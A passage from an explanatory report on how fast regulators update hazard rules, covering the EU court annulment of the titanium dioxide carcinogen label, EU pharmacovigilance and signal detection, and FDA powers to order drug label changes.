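The German company CWS Powder Coatings and other makers and users of the pigment sued the Commission, with support from chemical and paint associations. Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Slovenia supported the Commission, as did ECHA.

The companies' most successful argument concerned density. To judge the overload in the Heinrich study, RAC used a formula known as the Morrow calculation, which depends on how much space the dust takes up in the lungs. The volume of a given mass of dust is its mass divided by its density:

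V = m / ρ

RAC used the standard density of individual titanium dioxide particles. But particles this small tend to stick together in clumps, which are less dense than the particles themselves, so the same mass of dust occupies more of the lung. An overload that RAC considered acceptable could therefore have been excessive, which would make the study's tumours poor evidence that titanium dioxide causes cancer.

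RAC observed in its opinion that very small particles form clumps similar in size to larger particles, and it used this to predict where in the lungs the dust would settle. It did not explain why the same clumping made no difference to the density.

On 23 November 2022 the General Court found that RAC had made a "manifest error of assessment", the kind of serious and obvious mistake for which EU courts can annul a decision based on complex science. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, RAC's conclusion that the overload was acceptable was implausible because RAC had left out relevant factors. The Commission made the same error by basing its act on RAC's opinion.

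### Whether dust can be an intrinsic hazard

The General Court gave a second reason, which would matter even if RAC corrected its calculation. Under CLP, a substance counts as a carcinogen only if it has the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer. CLP does not define the phrase, and the judges read it literally, as the "properties which a substance has in and of itself". RAC had described the hazard of titanium dioxide as not intrinsic "in a classical sense", because it came from an accumulation of particles rather than from the pigment's chemistry. The Court held that such a hazard did not meet the criterion, because it arose only with particles of a certain size and form, and only in quantities large enough to overload the lungs.

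The Commission had pointed to other substances whose classification takes account of particle size or form. The Court replied that properties specific to those substances had still been decisive in classifying them. In its view, the evidence on titanium dioxide showed a general effect of particles.

Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, disagreed. According to *Titanium Dioxide*, an article by Kila (2025) for the law firm Fieldfisher, she thought that an intrinsic property could include a hazard that comes from a substance's form, physical state or use, and that a narrower reading would defeat the statute's aim of a high level of health protection. Her view has a practical advantage, because a worker who inhales too much of a powder needs a warning whether the harm comes from its chemistry or from the size of its particles. But if many dusts have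 the same effect, a label on titanium dioxide alone could lead people to think that a rival powder is safer when nobody has shown that it is. A general limit on workplace dust would deal with the problem more directly, but CLP is a labelling law and cannot set one.

The Court of Justice left this question open. It held that the General Court had discussed intrinsic properties only for completeness, and that the annulment would stand whatever the answer.

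### How far judges may go

The appeal concerned who should decide when scientists are uncertain. France and the Commission argued that the General Court had replaced the experts' judgement with its own. Ćapeta agreed, writing that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". She thought the judges should have asked only whether RAC had objectively examined the factors it needed to choose a density. In her view, RAC had known about clumping, and its insufficient explanation did not prove it had ignored the point. She would have allowed a court to reject the chosen value only if it was "scientifically impossible". Kila objects that companies could hardly ever prove this, so few classifications would fail the test.

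According to its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the Court upheld the annulment because RAC had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. RAC's opinion contained nothing to show that it had considered clumping when it chose the density. Authorities have wide discretion over complex science, but they must be able to show a court that they actually used it. The Court added that scientific uncertainty did not excuse RAC from this duty. It also found that the General Court had exceeded its powers by deciding for itself whether RAC's density value was appropriate, because that question required a scientific assessment.

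The Court also rejected Ćapeta's argument that, because CLP requires experts to weigh all the evidence together, no single study can be decisive. That argument would have protected many opinions from review. The Court held that experts may give some evidence more weight than the rest, and that the Morrow calculation had in fact been decisive in RAC's acceptance of the Heinrich study. An error in one calculation can therefore be enough to annul a classification, even one that cites dozens of other studies.

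The General Court's approach would have required RAC to use a density that the judges found plausible, while the Court of Justice's approach would have required it to address clumping and give reasons for its choice of density, for which a careful paragraph might have been enough. The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux doubts that this distinction holds, and sees in it a reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. Before judges can fault experts for overlooking a factor, they have to decide that the factor was relevant, which takes some scientific judgement.

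### Four years of labels

Companies had to comply with the new rules from 1 October 2021, according to the American Coatings Association. The rules covered mixtures as well as the pigment itself. Mixtures containing at least 1% of the small particles had to carry a printed hazard warning with the code EUH211, as Eurofins reported in *New statements for Titanium Dioxide mixtures*.

These warnings stayed in force after the General Court found the classification unlawful in 2022, because under the Court's Statute the annulment of an EU regulation takes effect only when the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. Suppliers therefore had to keep using the labels until 1 August 2025, almost three years after the judgment. In December 2025 the *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) clarified that related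 parts of the act, including its annex on warnings for mixtures, also counted as annulled. The annulment did not affect the other entries in the batch.

| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| RAC receives the French proposal | 27 May 2016 | – |
| RAC adopts its opinion | 14 September 2017 | 16 |
| Commission adopts the delegated act | 4 October 2019 | 25 |
| Official Journal publishes the act | 18 February 2020 | 4 |
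| Companies must comply | 1 October 2021 | 19 |
| General Court annuls the classification | 23 November 2022 | 14 |
| Court of Justice dismisses the appeals | 1 August 2025 | 32 |

The episode lasted nine years and two months. The first five years and four months, from proposal to compliance, were close to the time TPO took, so the procedure was not unusually slow for this list. Neither figure includes the time taken to detect a possible hazard. The Heinrich study was already 21 years old when France filed its proposal, but anyone who accepts the companies' criticism would say that good evidence was still lacking.

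### A corrected error or a warning to agencies

Industry's view is that the courts did their job. Kila argues that authorities can no longer use uncertainty as a blanket justification for decisions with serious consequences for companies, and will have to explain their reasoning more openly. Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented manufacturers, presents the judgment as setting the standard for judicial review. This view has considerable merit. Clumping was a known physical effect that bore directly on the study RAC relied on most, and five years of procedure after the proposal had produced no explanation of why it could be ignored. But the claim that the courts corrected a scientific error goes further than the final judgment. The Court of Justice found a gap in the reasoning and did not rule that the density was wrong, and nobody has shown in court that a better calculation would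 have cleared the powder.

foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* calls the judgment contradictory and says it could invite more challenges to hazard classifications. An agency that has to show it considered every relevant factor cannot know in advance which one a company's lawyers will choose several years later. The safe response is to answer every comment at length, commission more analysis and avoid substances with well-funded defenders. That would lengthen the update lag for all substances, including those whose classification nobody contests.

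This is still a prediction, and the titanium dioxide case offers only limited support for it. The lawsuit did not delay the warnings, which stayed on products throughout. Close review does not always favour industry either, since the same courts annulled the REACH authorisations for lead chromate pigments and chromium trioxide. The case does show that a technical update has to pass two tests. The first is CLP itself, which requires fairly little evidence for a category 2 classification, and tumours in one species were enough for RAC. The second is court review, which requires a written record that connects the decisive evidence to the conclusion and answers the obvious objections.

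A national authority could submit a new proposal that treats density more fully. It would still face the General Court's narrow reading of "intrinsic property", which the Court of Justice neither confirmed nor rejected. It could also spend another five years on the procedure before finding out whether the law allows the classification.

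## European medicines: from a suspected side effect to a binding change

The EU took more than five years to move from France's proposal on titanium dioxide to the warning labels. It can add a new warning to a medicine within weeks, largely because regulators keep collecting evidence on a medicine after they approve it. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people at most, so a side effect that affects one user in 50,000 will hardly ever appear in them. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines already on sale to find such effects and act on them.

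National medicines agencies share this work with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam. The Commission authorises some medicines for the whole EU, while many older ones have separate national authorisations.

### Benfluorex and the law of 2010

The French company Servier began selling benfluorex, under the name Mediator, in 1976. It was meant for diabetics and people with high blood fats, but doctors also prescribed it widely for weight loss. The body converts it into norfenfluramine, which can damage heart valves. Fenfluramine, a slimming drug that produces the same substance, left the market in 1997, but Mediator stayed on sale in France until November 2009. By then, the lung specialist Irène Frachon had collected cases at her hospital in Brest. About five million people had taken Mediator, and estimates of deaths range from about 500 to 2,000. In 2021 a Paris court convicted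 Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the French medicines regulator for failing to act sooner.

The Commission proposed a reform of pharmacovigilance in December 2008, before the scandal broke. Parliament and the Council adopted it in December 2010, when Mediator was front-page news in France, and it applied from July 2012. Several of its provisions were relevant to the Mediator case. It widened the definition of an adverse reaction, which had covered only harm at normal doses, to any response to a medicine that is "noxious and unintended", in the text reproduced by EU Monitor. This includes harm from misuse and from unapproved uses such as slimming. The reform also allowed patients across the EU to report side effects directly. It created the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) within EMA, separate from the committee that recommends approvals, so that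 the people who approved a medicine would not be the only ones judging whether that decision was wrong.

Legislators added a further safeguard in 2012. Servier had stopped selling benfluorex in Spain and Italy years before France acted, without citing safety. A company that stops selling a medicine must now tell the authorities why, and if the reason is safety, the authorities must start an urgent EU review.

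### From a report to a new warning

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a side effect can report it to the national agency or the company. Under the rules as amended by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), the report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and the name of the medicine. Nobody has to show that the medicine caused the reaction. Companies and national agencies must send serious cases to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90.

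EMA and the national agencies then screen the database for safety signals, meaning evidence strong enough to justify checking for a new link between a medicine and a harm. They receive a statistical summary for each substance every one, three or six months. Staff examine unusual combinations of medicine and reaction, read the individual cases and search the scientific literature. If a signal seems valid and needs further analysis, EMA or a national agency must confirm it within 30 days, and it goes to PRAC. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage.

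| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports on medicines already on sale | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals that PRAC assessed | 60 |
| Signals that led PRAC to recommend new product information | 26 |

National agencies supplied 27 of the 60 confirmed signals, and EMA's own review supplied the other 33. EMA closed about three quarters of its potential signals without taking them further. A report therefore needs very little evidence and each later stage needs more, so officials can examine many suspicions without alarming patients about all of them.

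PRAC meets every month and consists of a member from each national agency, six independent experts appointed by the Commission, and representatives of patients and health professionals. It usually asks the company for all its data on the suspected reaction, and one of its members leads the assessment. It can then recommend a new warning, a further study, continued monitoring or a full review. The warnings of 2025 covered reactions ranging from eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib to blood cancers with the antipsychotic clozapine.

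PRAC's recommendation is formally only advice, but it takes effect because EU law requires companies to keep their product information in line with current scientific knowledge, including recommendations published on the EU's medicines portal. PRAC suggests the wording, and the company applies to change its leaflet and instructions for doctors, often within two months. If the company refuses, the authorities can change, suspend or revoke its authorisation. Unlike a chemicals restriction, a routine warning on a medicine needs no committee vote or veto period, because it changes the terms on which particular companies may sell particular products.

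Some signals take longer to resolve. At the end of 2025, 21 of the year's 60 signals were still open, and PRAC had moved eight of these into its assessment of periodic safety reports. For older medicines, these reports can be several years apart, and each assessment takes months.

### How to calculate a signal

There are well over a million reports a year, too many to read with equal care, so the agencies use statistics to decide where to look first. The usual method compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one medicine with how often it appears in reports about all other medicines. The numbers below are invented.

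| Invented example | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine X | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | c = 4,000 | d = 996,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.4% = 5

Liver failure makes up five times as large a share of the reports on medicine X as of the reports on other medicines. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

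ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (20 × 996,000) / (980 × 4,000) ≈ 5.08

The two ratios are close when the reaction is rare. EMEA's draft *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) dealt with the PRR, and EudraVigilance now routinely uses the ROR.

A ratio based on very few reports could easily be due to chance, so analysts use the lower end of its 95% confidence interval:

lower bound = exp[ln(ROR) − 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

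For medicine X this gives about 3.3. If the medicine had only 50 reports, one of them of liver failure, the ROR would still be 5.08 but the lower bound would fall to about 0.7. A common rule flags a combination when the lower bound exceeds 1 and the number of reports reaches a set minimum. Where to set these limits matters more than which ratio to use, according to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). If the limits are too low, staff waste time on false alarms, and if they are too high, staff find real side effects late or never.

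Even a high ratio with a high lower bound does not prove that the medicine caused the harm. Doctors may prescribe medicine X mainly to people with hepatitis, whose livers are already damaged. A newspaper article about liver damage may prompt people to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. The database also does not record how many people took the medicine, so 20 cases could come from ten thousand users or ten million.

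A low ratio can mislead too. Suppose publicity brings in another 1,000 reports about medicine X, all of nausea. The share of reports that mention liver failure falls from 2% to 1%, and the PRR falls from 5 to 2.5, although the medicine is as dangerous as before. For these reasons, the agencies use the ratio to choose which cases to read, and base their decisions on the cases, clinical studies and what is known about the biology.

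### Urgent procedures and their deadlines

When a routine assessment would take too long, authorities and companies have faster options. The most formal is the urgent Union procedure in Article 107i of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). A member state or the Commission must start it if safety data lead it to consider suspending or revoking an authorisation, banning supply or refusing a renewal. For a smaller change, such as a lower dose, it must start the procedure only if it considers urgent action necessary. The evidence threshold is low, because the authority does not have to prove that action is justified before starting the procedure.

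EMA announces the review, and companies, health professionals and patients can submit evidence. PRAC has 60 days to make a recommendation. If at least one of the medicines has an EU-wide authorisation, the recommendation goes to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which also recommends approvals. Otherwise it goes to a coordination group of national agencies. Either body has 30 days to reach a position and must give scientific reasons for any departure from PRAC's advice. If the coordination group agrees unanimously, member states carry out the decision directly. In all other cases the Commission has 15 days to draft a binding decision, which it then adopts.

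Patients may need protection before that. The table shows who can act in the meantime.

| Measure | Who takes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National suspension | A member state, where public health urgently requires it | The state informs the others, EMA and the Commission by the next working day |
| Temporary measures | The Commission, for EU-wide authorisations; it can also ask member states to act on national ones | Immediately, at any stage of the procedure |
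| Urgent safety restriction | The company, on its own initiative | It counts as accepted if the authority does not object within 24 hours; the company must apply for the formal change within 15 days |

The third option comes from the EU's rules on changes to authorisations. A company that discovers a danger can have a restriction in place the next day and complete the paperwork afterwards. An authority has little reason to make the company wait, because the company is tightening the conditions on its own product.

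Regulators can also relax temporary measures once better evidence arrives. In 2025 PRAC examined reports that elderly people had needed hospital treatment after a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. The Commission triggered a full review under a related procedure for EU-wide authorisations. In May EMA advised against giving the vaccine to anyone aged 65 or over during the review. In July PRAC lifted the age limit but recommended the vaccine only for people at significant risk of infection. If regulators can reverse a restriction within two months, they can justify imposing it on weaker evidence.

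### One month for a vaccine

The Commission authorised AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 29 January 2021. On 7 March Austria stopped using one batch after a death and a serious illness involving blood clots. Denmark halted all use of the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March.

PRAC gave its first conclusions on 18 March. According to EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), it had 469 reports of clots of all kinds, 191 of them from the European Economic Area, which was fewer than would be expected among the same number of unvaccinated people. PRAC therefore found no increase in the overall risk of clots. The danger appeared only when rarer conditions were examined separately. A few patients had an unusual combination of clots and low blood platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Among vaccinated people under 50, doctors had reported 12 cases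 of clots in the veins that drain the brain within two weeks of the injection, when 1.35 were expected.

By 22 March EudraVigilance held 62 cases of clots in the brain's veins and 24 in the veins of the abdomen, and 18 of these 86 patients had died. The cases came mainly from Europe and the UK, where about 25 million people had received the vaccine, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*. That is roughly one reported case for every 290,000 people vaccinated. On 7 April, exactly one month after Austria's decision, PRAC concluded that the product information should list the condition as a very rare side effect. EMA announced this conclusion in *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021).

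EMA did this by treating the clots as an ordinary safety signal on an accelerated timetable, with extra PRAC meetings, rather than using the urgent Union procedure. The conditions for detecting a side effect were also unusually good. Millions of people received the same product within weeks, health services recorded the dates, the illness was dramatic and appeared soon after the injection, and doctors across Europe had heard about it.

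The decision was less successful at keeping national policies consistent. PRAC found that the benefits still outweighed the risks overall and set no age limit. France had already restricted the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, and Germany to those aged 60 and over. Denmark stopped using it altogether on 14 April. These differences were partly justified, because the balance of benefit and risk depended on a person's age and on how much virus was circulating locally. Health ministers discussed the vaccine on 7 April, and the Commission then asked EMA for a further analysis to put the risk in context.

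### Valproate: a warning that did not reach patients

Doctors have used valproate to treat epilepsy since the 1960s, and they also use it for bipolar disorder and, in some countries, to prevent migraine. About 10% of children exposed to it in the womb have a birth defect, compared with 2 to 3% of children generally. Up to 30 to 40% of exposed children have developmental problems such as delayed speech, lower intelligence or autism. French researchers reported a link with spina bifida, a defect of the spine, in 1982. Good evidence of harm to intelligence took much longer because researchers had to follow children until they were old enough to be tested.

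In November 2014, after a PRAC review, the national agencies agreed that doctors should not prescribe valproate to girls, or to women who could become pregnant, unless other treatments had failed or caused intolerable side effects. They also required women taking it to use effective contraception and companies to supply educational material, which formally completed the update.

In March 2017 France asked for a new review because the measures were not working well enough. PRAC held its first public hearing that September, where patients and families described women who had never received the warnings. On 31 May 2018, three and a half years after the first measures, the Commission banned the use of valproate in pregnancy for migraine and bipolar disorder, and for epilepsy unless no other treatment is suitable. Women who could become pregnant may now take it only within a pregnancy prevention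 programme, which includes contraception, pregnancy tests as needed, a yearly review by a specialist and a signed form confirming that they understand the risk. The packet also carries a visual warning.

The vaccine and valproate cases differ most before and after the regulator's decision. With the vaccine, suspected reactions appeared within two weeks, and vaccination centres could change their practice the next morning. With valproate, the harm could take years to recognise, and a child's difficulties at school are hard to link to a medicine the mother took before the birth using a database of suspected reactions. After the decision, the new instructions depended on thousands of doctors reading them and acting on them during short appointments. Measuring the update lag to the day a rule binds would make the 2014 measures look finished, although many patients were no better protected.

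The 2014 measures mainly provided information about the risk, whereas the 2018 measures required specific steps before a woman could receive the medicine. After the later review, the companies also had to study children whose fathers had taken valproate. The results suggested a possible higher risk of developmental disorders, and in January 2024 PRAC recommended precautions for men as well. According to EMA, a signal on the same question was still open at the end of 2025.

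### How fast the system works, and what it misses

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines withdrawn somewhere in the world since 1950 because of side effects. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and this delay did not shorten consistently over the decades. Most of the withdrawals came before PRAC existed, so the finding is more about the problem the 2010 law was meant to solve than about the present system.

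Citeline reported that a study of PRAC's first six years counted about 26,000 potential signals and 453 recommendations, just over half of which were for changes to product information. EMA officials took part in the study and concluded that the system was performing well. The figures suggest a busy system that often reaches a decision, but they don't measure how many dangers it missed. The officials also thought a comparison with other regulators would be useful.

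Most side effects never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from twelve countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported, though the rate was somewhat lower for serious reactions. Because the PRR and ROR compare shares of reports, under-reporting distorts them only if doctors omit some kinds of reaction more often than others. Doctors are more likely to report a sudden death after a new vaccine than a heart valve problem in an overweight diabetic, which is one reason why benfluorex stayed on the market so long. Patients can fill some of these gaps, but the number of reports they submitted in the EU fell by 11% in 2025, to 113,300.

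### Who sits on the committee

PRAC's members must not have financial or other interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect their impartiality. They declare their interests every year, EMA publishes the declarations, and a member with a relevant past connection may have to stay out of a discussion or a vote. Staff and experts at the national agencies face a similar ban. PRAC is also more open than the REACH Committee, because EMA publishes its agendas, minutes and recommendations, and a recommendation under the urgent procedure must record any dissenting views.

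The courts enforce these rules. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled a refusal to authorise a medicine for alcohol dependence, in part because an expert EMA had consulted was working on a rival product. EMA then tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. The ruling helped a company, but the principle behind it protects patients equally well when an expert is too friendly to the manufacturer.

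Rules on personal interests cannot remove every source of influence. Fees from companies provide most of EMA's income, and companies run many of the safety studies that PRAC orders. They also hold the most detailed data on their own products, as chemical manufacturers do. Their position is weaker in medicines because doctors and patients can report suspected side effects without going through them, and public officials screen the database of reports themselves.

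### How the duties on companies change

The rules on how companies must look for side effects also need updating. The statute sets the main duties, Implementing Regulation 520/2012 gives the binding detail, and guidance documents known as GVP modules explain how to comply. Companies may use other methods if these also satisfy the regulation. EMA writes the modules with the national agencies. The 2017 guideline on statistics, for example, took effect about seventeen months after EMA finalised its first draft, a period that included a ten-week public consultation.

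The regulation originally required companies to monitor EudraVigilance for signals and notify the authorities of any they considered valid. In February 2018 EMA began a pilot that applied this duty only to a limited list of substances. By the end of 2025 companies had sent 61 separate notifications, of which the authorities accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one. The companies were duplicating the work of EMA and the national agencies, and the separate notifications had added almost nothing.

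The Commission published a draft amendment on 18 December 2024 and gave the public four weeks to comment, according to Europalov's *Overvåking av legemidler*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation. After the committee of member states gave its opinion, the Commission adopted the act on 22 July 2025. Companies must still monitor the database and use it together with their other sources, but they no longer have to send signals from it as separate notifications. If they discover a danger that may need urgent action, EMA still tells them in its guidance to report it within three working days. The new rules on signals applied from 12 August 2025, less than eight months after the draft appeared. Most of the amendment's other changes, including stricter rules on subcontractors, followed in February 2026.

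Drafting and adoption were quick, but the pilot had been running for almost seven years before the Commission proposed the change. As with valproate, most of the delay came before the formal procedure started. A requirement that wastes effort does less harm than a missing warning, which may be why nobody hurried.

The statute is changing far more slowly. The Commission proposed a general reform of medicines law in April 2023, and Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. The new directive and regulation enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a network for research on children's medicines. EMA will reduce its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, keeping PRAC. A compromise text from the Council of the European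 Union in March 2026 kept the conditions for starting the urgent Union procedure almost word for word.

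## United States medicines: label changes the regulator can order

European authorities can change a medicine's authorisation if the company refuses to add a warning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no such power until 2007. It controlled the wording of a label before approving a medicine, but had to negotiate any later changes with the company. In American law, the label includes the instructions for doctors as well as the text on the package.

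The painkiller Vioxx, which FDA approved in 1999, showed how slow negotiation could be. In March 2000 its maker, Merck, completed the VIGOR trial, in which patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck sent FDA the results that June, but the label did not change until 11 April 2002, according to a statement to the Senate Finance Committee published on govinfo. Merck marketed the drug aggressively during those 22 months, when most doctors and patients did not know about the risk.

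FDA and Merck negotiated for fourteen of those months, from February 2001 to April 2002. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of FDA's Office of New Drugs, told senators in March 2005 that each side had rejected many of the other's proposals. She said FDA lacked "the authority to tell a company" how its label had to look, KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* reported. The label FDA and Merck agreed on described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose, according to Kweder's written testimony. It also cited a trial in Alzheimer's patients that had so far found no added risk. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

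FDA could put pressure on a company by warning the public itself, taking legal action on the ground that the missing warning made the product misbranded, or starting proceedings to withdraw approval. But withdrawal was undesirable if some patients were benefiting, and negotiations were "often protracted", according to FDA's *Guidance for Industry on Safety Labeling Changes*.

The industry's trade association considered FDA's existing powers over labels adequate, and Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA official who later headed the agency, said it did not use them well. BioSpace's *FDA* reported another former official's testimony that Merck could have warned about heart attacks as soon as the first evidence appeared, without waiting for FDA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that FDA also lacked clear criteria for deciding which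 safety action to take and when, as Healio (2006) reported. Congress dealt mainly with FDA's lack of authority, in a law signed in September 2007.

### Ninety days from notice to new label

Section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act limits how long a company can negotiate label changes with FDA. When FDA learns of new information that it decides belongs on the label, it must promptly notify the company. The statute sets deadlines for the steps that follow.

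| Step | Deadline | Latest day after notice |
|---|---|---|
| The company submits a new label, or a statement explaining why no change is warranted | 30 days after notice | 30 |
| If FDA disagrees, the two sides discuss the change | 30 days after the company's response | 60 |
| FDA may order the change it considers appropriate | 15 days after discussions end | 75 |
| The company may appeal within FDA | 5 days after receiving the order | 80 |
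| The company submits the label that FDA ordered | 15 days after the order | 90 |

FDA can shorten these deadlines to protect public health. It can also extend the discussions, and the statute sets no limit on an extension. FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) gives possible reasons for an extension, such as a large number of affected products or the need to consult an advisory committee.

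"New safety information" must concern a serious risk. It can come from a trial, a report of a side effect, a later study, the scientific literature, other suitable data or a new analysis of old data. Since 2018 FDA has also been able to require a label change when a drug works less well than expected, though it generally intends to do so only if this creates a serious risk. A warning requires "reasonable evidence of a causal association", and *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that "reasonable" is open to interpretation. FDA can issue an order without first persuading a committee or a court, but the official who decides must be at least as senior as those who can approve a drug.

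A company that disobeys an order cannot legally ship the medicine, and FDA can seek to seize stock or obtain an injunction. Fines reach $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, or up to $10 million if the company keeps violating the order after a written warning. For most manufacturers, losing the right to sell the product would matter far more than the fine.

FDA seldom issues an order. Its drug centre's list, *Safety Labeling Change Orders*, contains 70 order letters from July 2008 to March 2026, only six of them since the start of 2018. Fifty-two of the letters concern generic drugs, but some went to large companies, including Amgen over its anaemia drugs in 2008 and Eli Lilly over Prozac in 2021. Orders may be rare because companies give in, knowing that one would follow if they refused. FDA may also soften its wording to reach agreement. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because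 FDA treats its first letter to a single company as confidential.

Label changes that affect a whole class of drugs are harder to manage, and Pink Sheet's *With New Power, New Problems* described them as one of FDA's biggest problems under the law. Under the draft guidance, FDA intends to write to all the companies on the same day, set a single deadline for discussions and approve the other labels even if one company has not agreed. Makers of generics usually copy the brand's label, so FDA generally waits until that label has changed and then gives them 30 days to update theirs.

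### Studies and risk programmes

The 2007 law also let FDA order companies to investigate a risk after approval. FDA must use the least demanding method that will answer the question. It can require an observational study only if side-effect reports and its own surveillance data are insufficient, and a clinical trial only if an observational study would also be insufficient. The company must submit a timetable and report its progress, and it breaks the law if it misses a deadline without good cause. In fiscal year 2024, 70% of open requirements were on schedule, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff.

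The third power is to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a programme that a company must run when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. A REMS may require only a leaflet for patients. The one for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, requires women who could become pregnant to take pregnancy tests before they can receive the drug, much like the EU's programme for valproate. FDA can also require a REMS after approval if new safety information justifies it, and the company then has 120 days to propose one, under the U.S. Code (2010).

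FDA used all three powers on Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric reactions. It required a REMS and further study in May 2008, and settled the details of a randomised trial in March 2010, according to a presentation by Racoosin (2025). In July 2009 it also required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. The trial enrolled about 8,000 people. Its results, released in 2016, showed no significant increase in these reactions, and FDA removed the boxed warning that December. The warning had been in place for more than seven years and may have deterred smokers whom the drug would have helped.

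### How long warnings take

The 90 days begin only when FDA sends its notice, and most of the update lag comes earlier. *Evaluation of FDA safety‐related drug label changes in 2010* (Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues, 2013) used FDA's internal files to study 371 drugs. The median label change came 11 years after approval. Companies initiated 58% of the changes and FDA the rest. Spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and others contributed evidence on 52% of the safety issues. About two thirds of FDA's major safety actions in 2009, such as boxed warnings and withdrawals, relied on such reports, according to a review cited in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*.

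FDA may lack good evidence of a reaction for much of the eleven years between a drug's approval and the warning. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* examined a group of especially severe reactions, which doctors first described in journals a median of 7.5 years after approval. In ten cases, the new warning came in the same year as the first published report or the year after. For these drugs, detecting the reaction took much longer than deciding to add the warning.

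FDA publishes new safety signals every quarter. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) traced 603 signals that FDA reported between 2008 and 2019. FDA had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, and 78% of these led to action, nearly always a label change. The paper also searched for published studies on signals from 2014 and 2015. It found relevant research on 57 resolved signals, but this research supported FDA's action in only 17 cases.

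The researchers inferred that FDA has "a low evidentiary threshold" for adding side effects to labels, as HCPLive reported, though they acknowledged that the agency may have relied on unpublished evidence. A low threshold is easier to defend for a warning than for a ban, because a warning leaves the drug available.

The time FDA takes to resolve a signal also varies widely. FDA's quarterly list *October - December 2022* (2023) included a signal for injectable cabotegravir, an HIV drug whose label changed in February 2023. A signal from late 2023 linked the painkiller acetaminophen to metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the body, and in March 2026 FDA was still deciding whether to act.

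It is uncertain whether the 2007 law made FDA act faster on drug safety. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) compared 164 drugs approved before the law took effect with 396 approved afterwards. It found no statistically significant difference in the time from approval to the first safety withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication. Among drugs with such an action in their first five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after. But the study left out ordinary label changes. It also counted from approval, so if risks were slow to be detected, the results could hide much quicker negotiation between FDA and manufacturers.

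### Accelerated approval: permission first, proof later

FDA uses label orders to add requirements as evidence of harm accumulates. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, FDA lets a drug for a serious condition onto the market before the company has fully proved that the drug works. The company must first show that the drug affects an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer survival. It must then usually run a confirmatory trial, and FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company neglects it.

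Once the drug is on sale, a company that doubts its own product has little reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly. In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of these had a trial past its original completion date. Even a finished trial did not always lead to quick action. FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011, and a confirmatory trial published in 2019 found no benefit. FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the company contested this and the drug stayed approved until April 2023.

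In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In draft guidance of January 2025, FDA said a trial would generally count as under way only once it had begun enrolling patients. FDA must set conditions for the trial, such as a target completion date, by the day of approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is an offence. Congress also simplified the withdrawal of approval. FDA must still give its reasons, offer a meeting and a written appeal, and take public comments, but it no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that Makena's maker received. Confirmatory trials often take years, so it is too early to say how much these powers have reduced delays.

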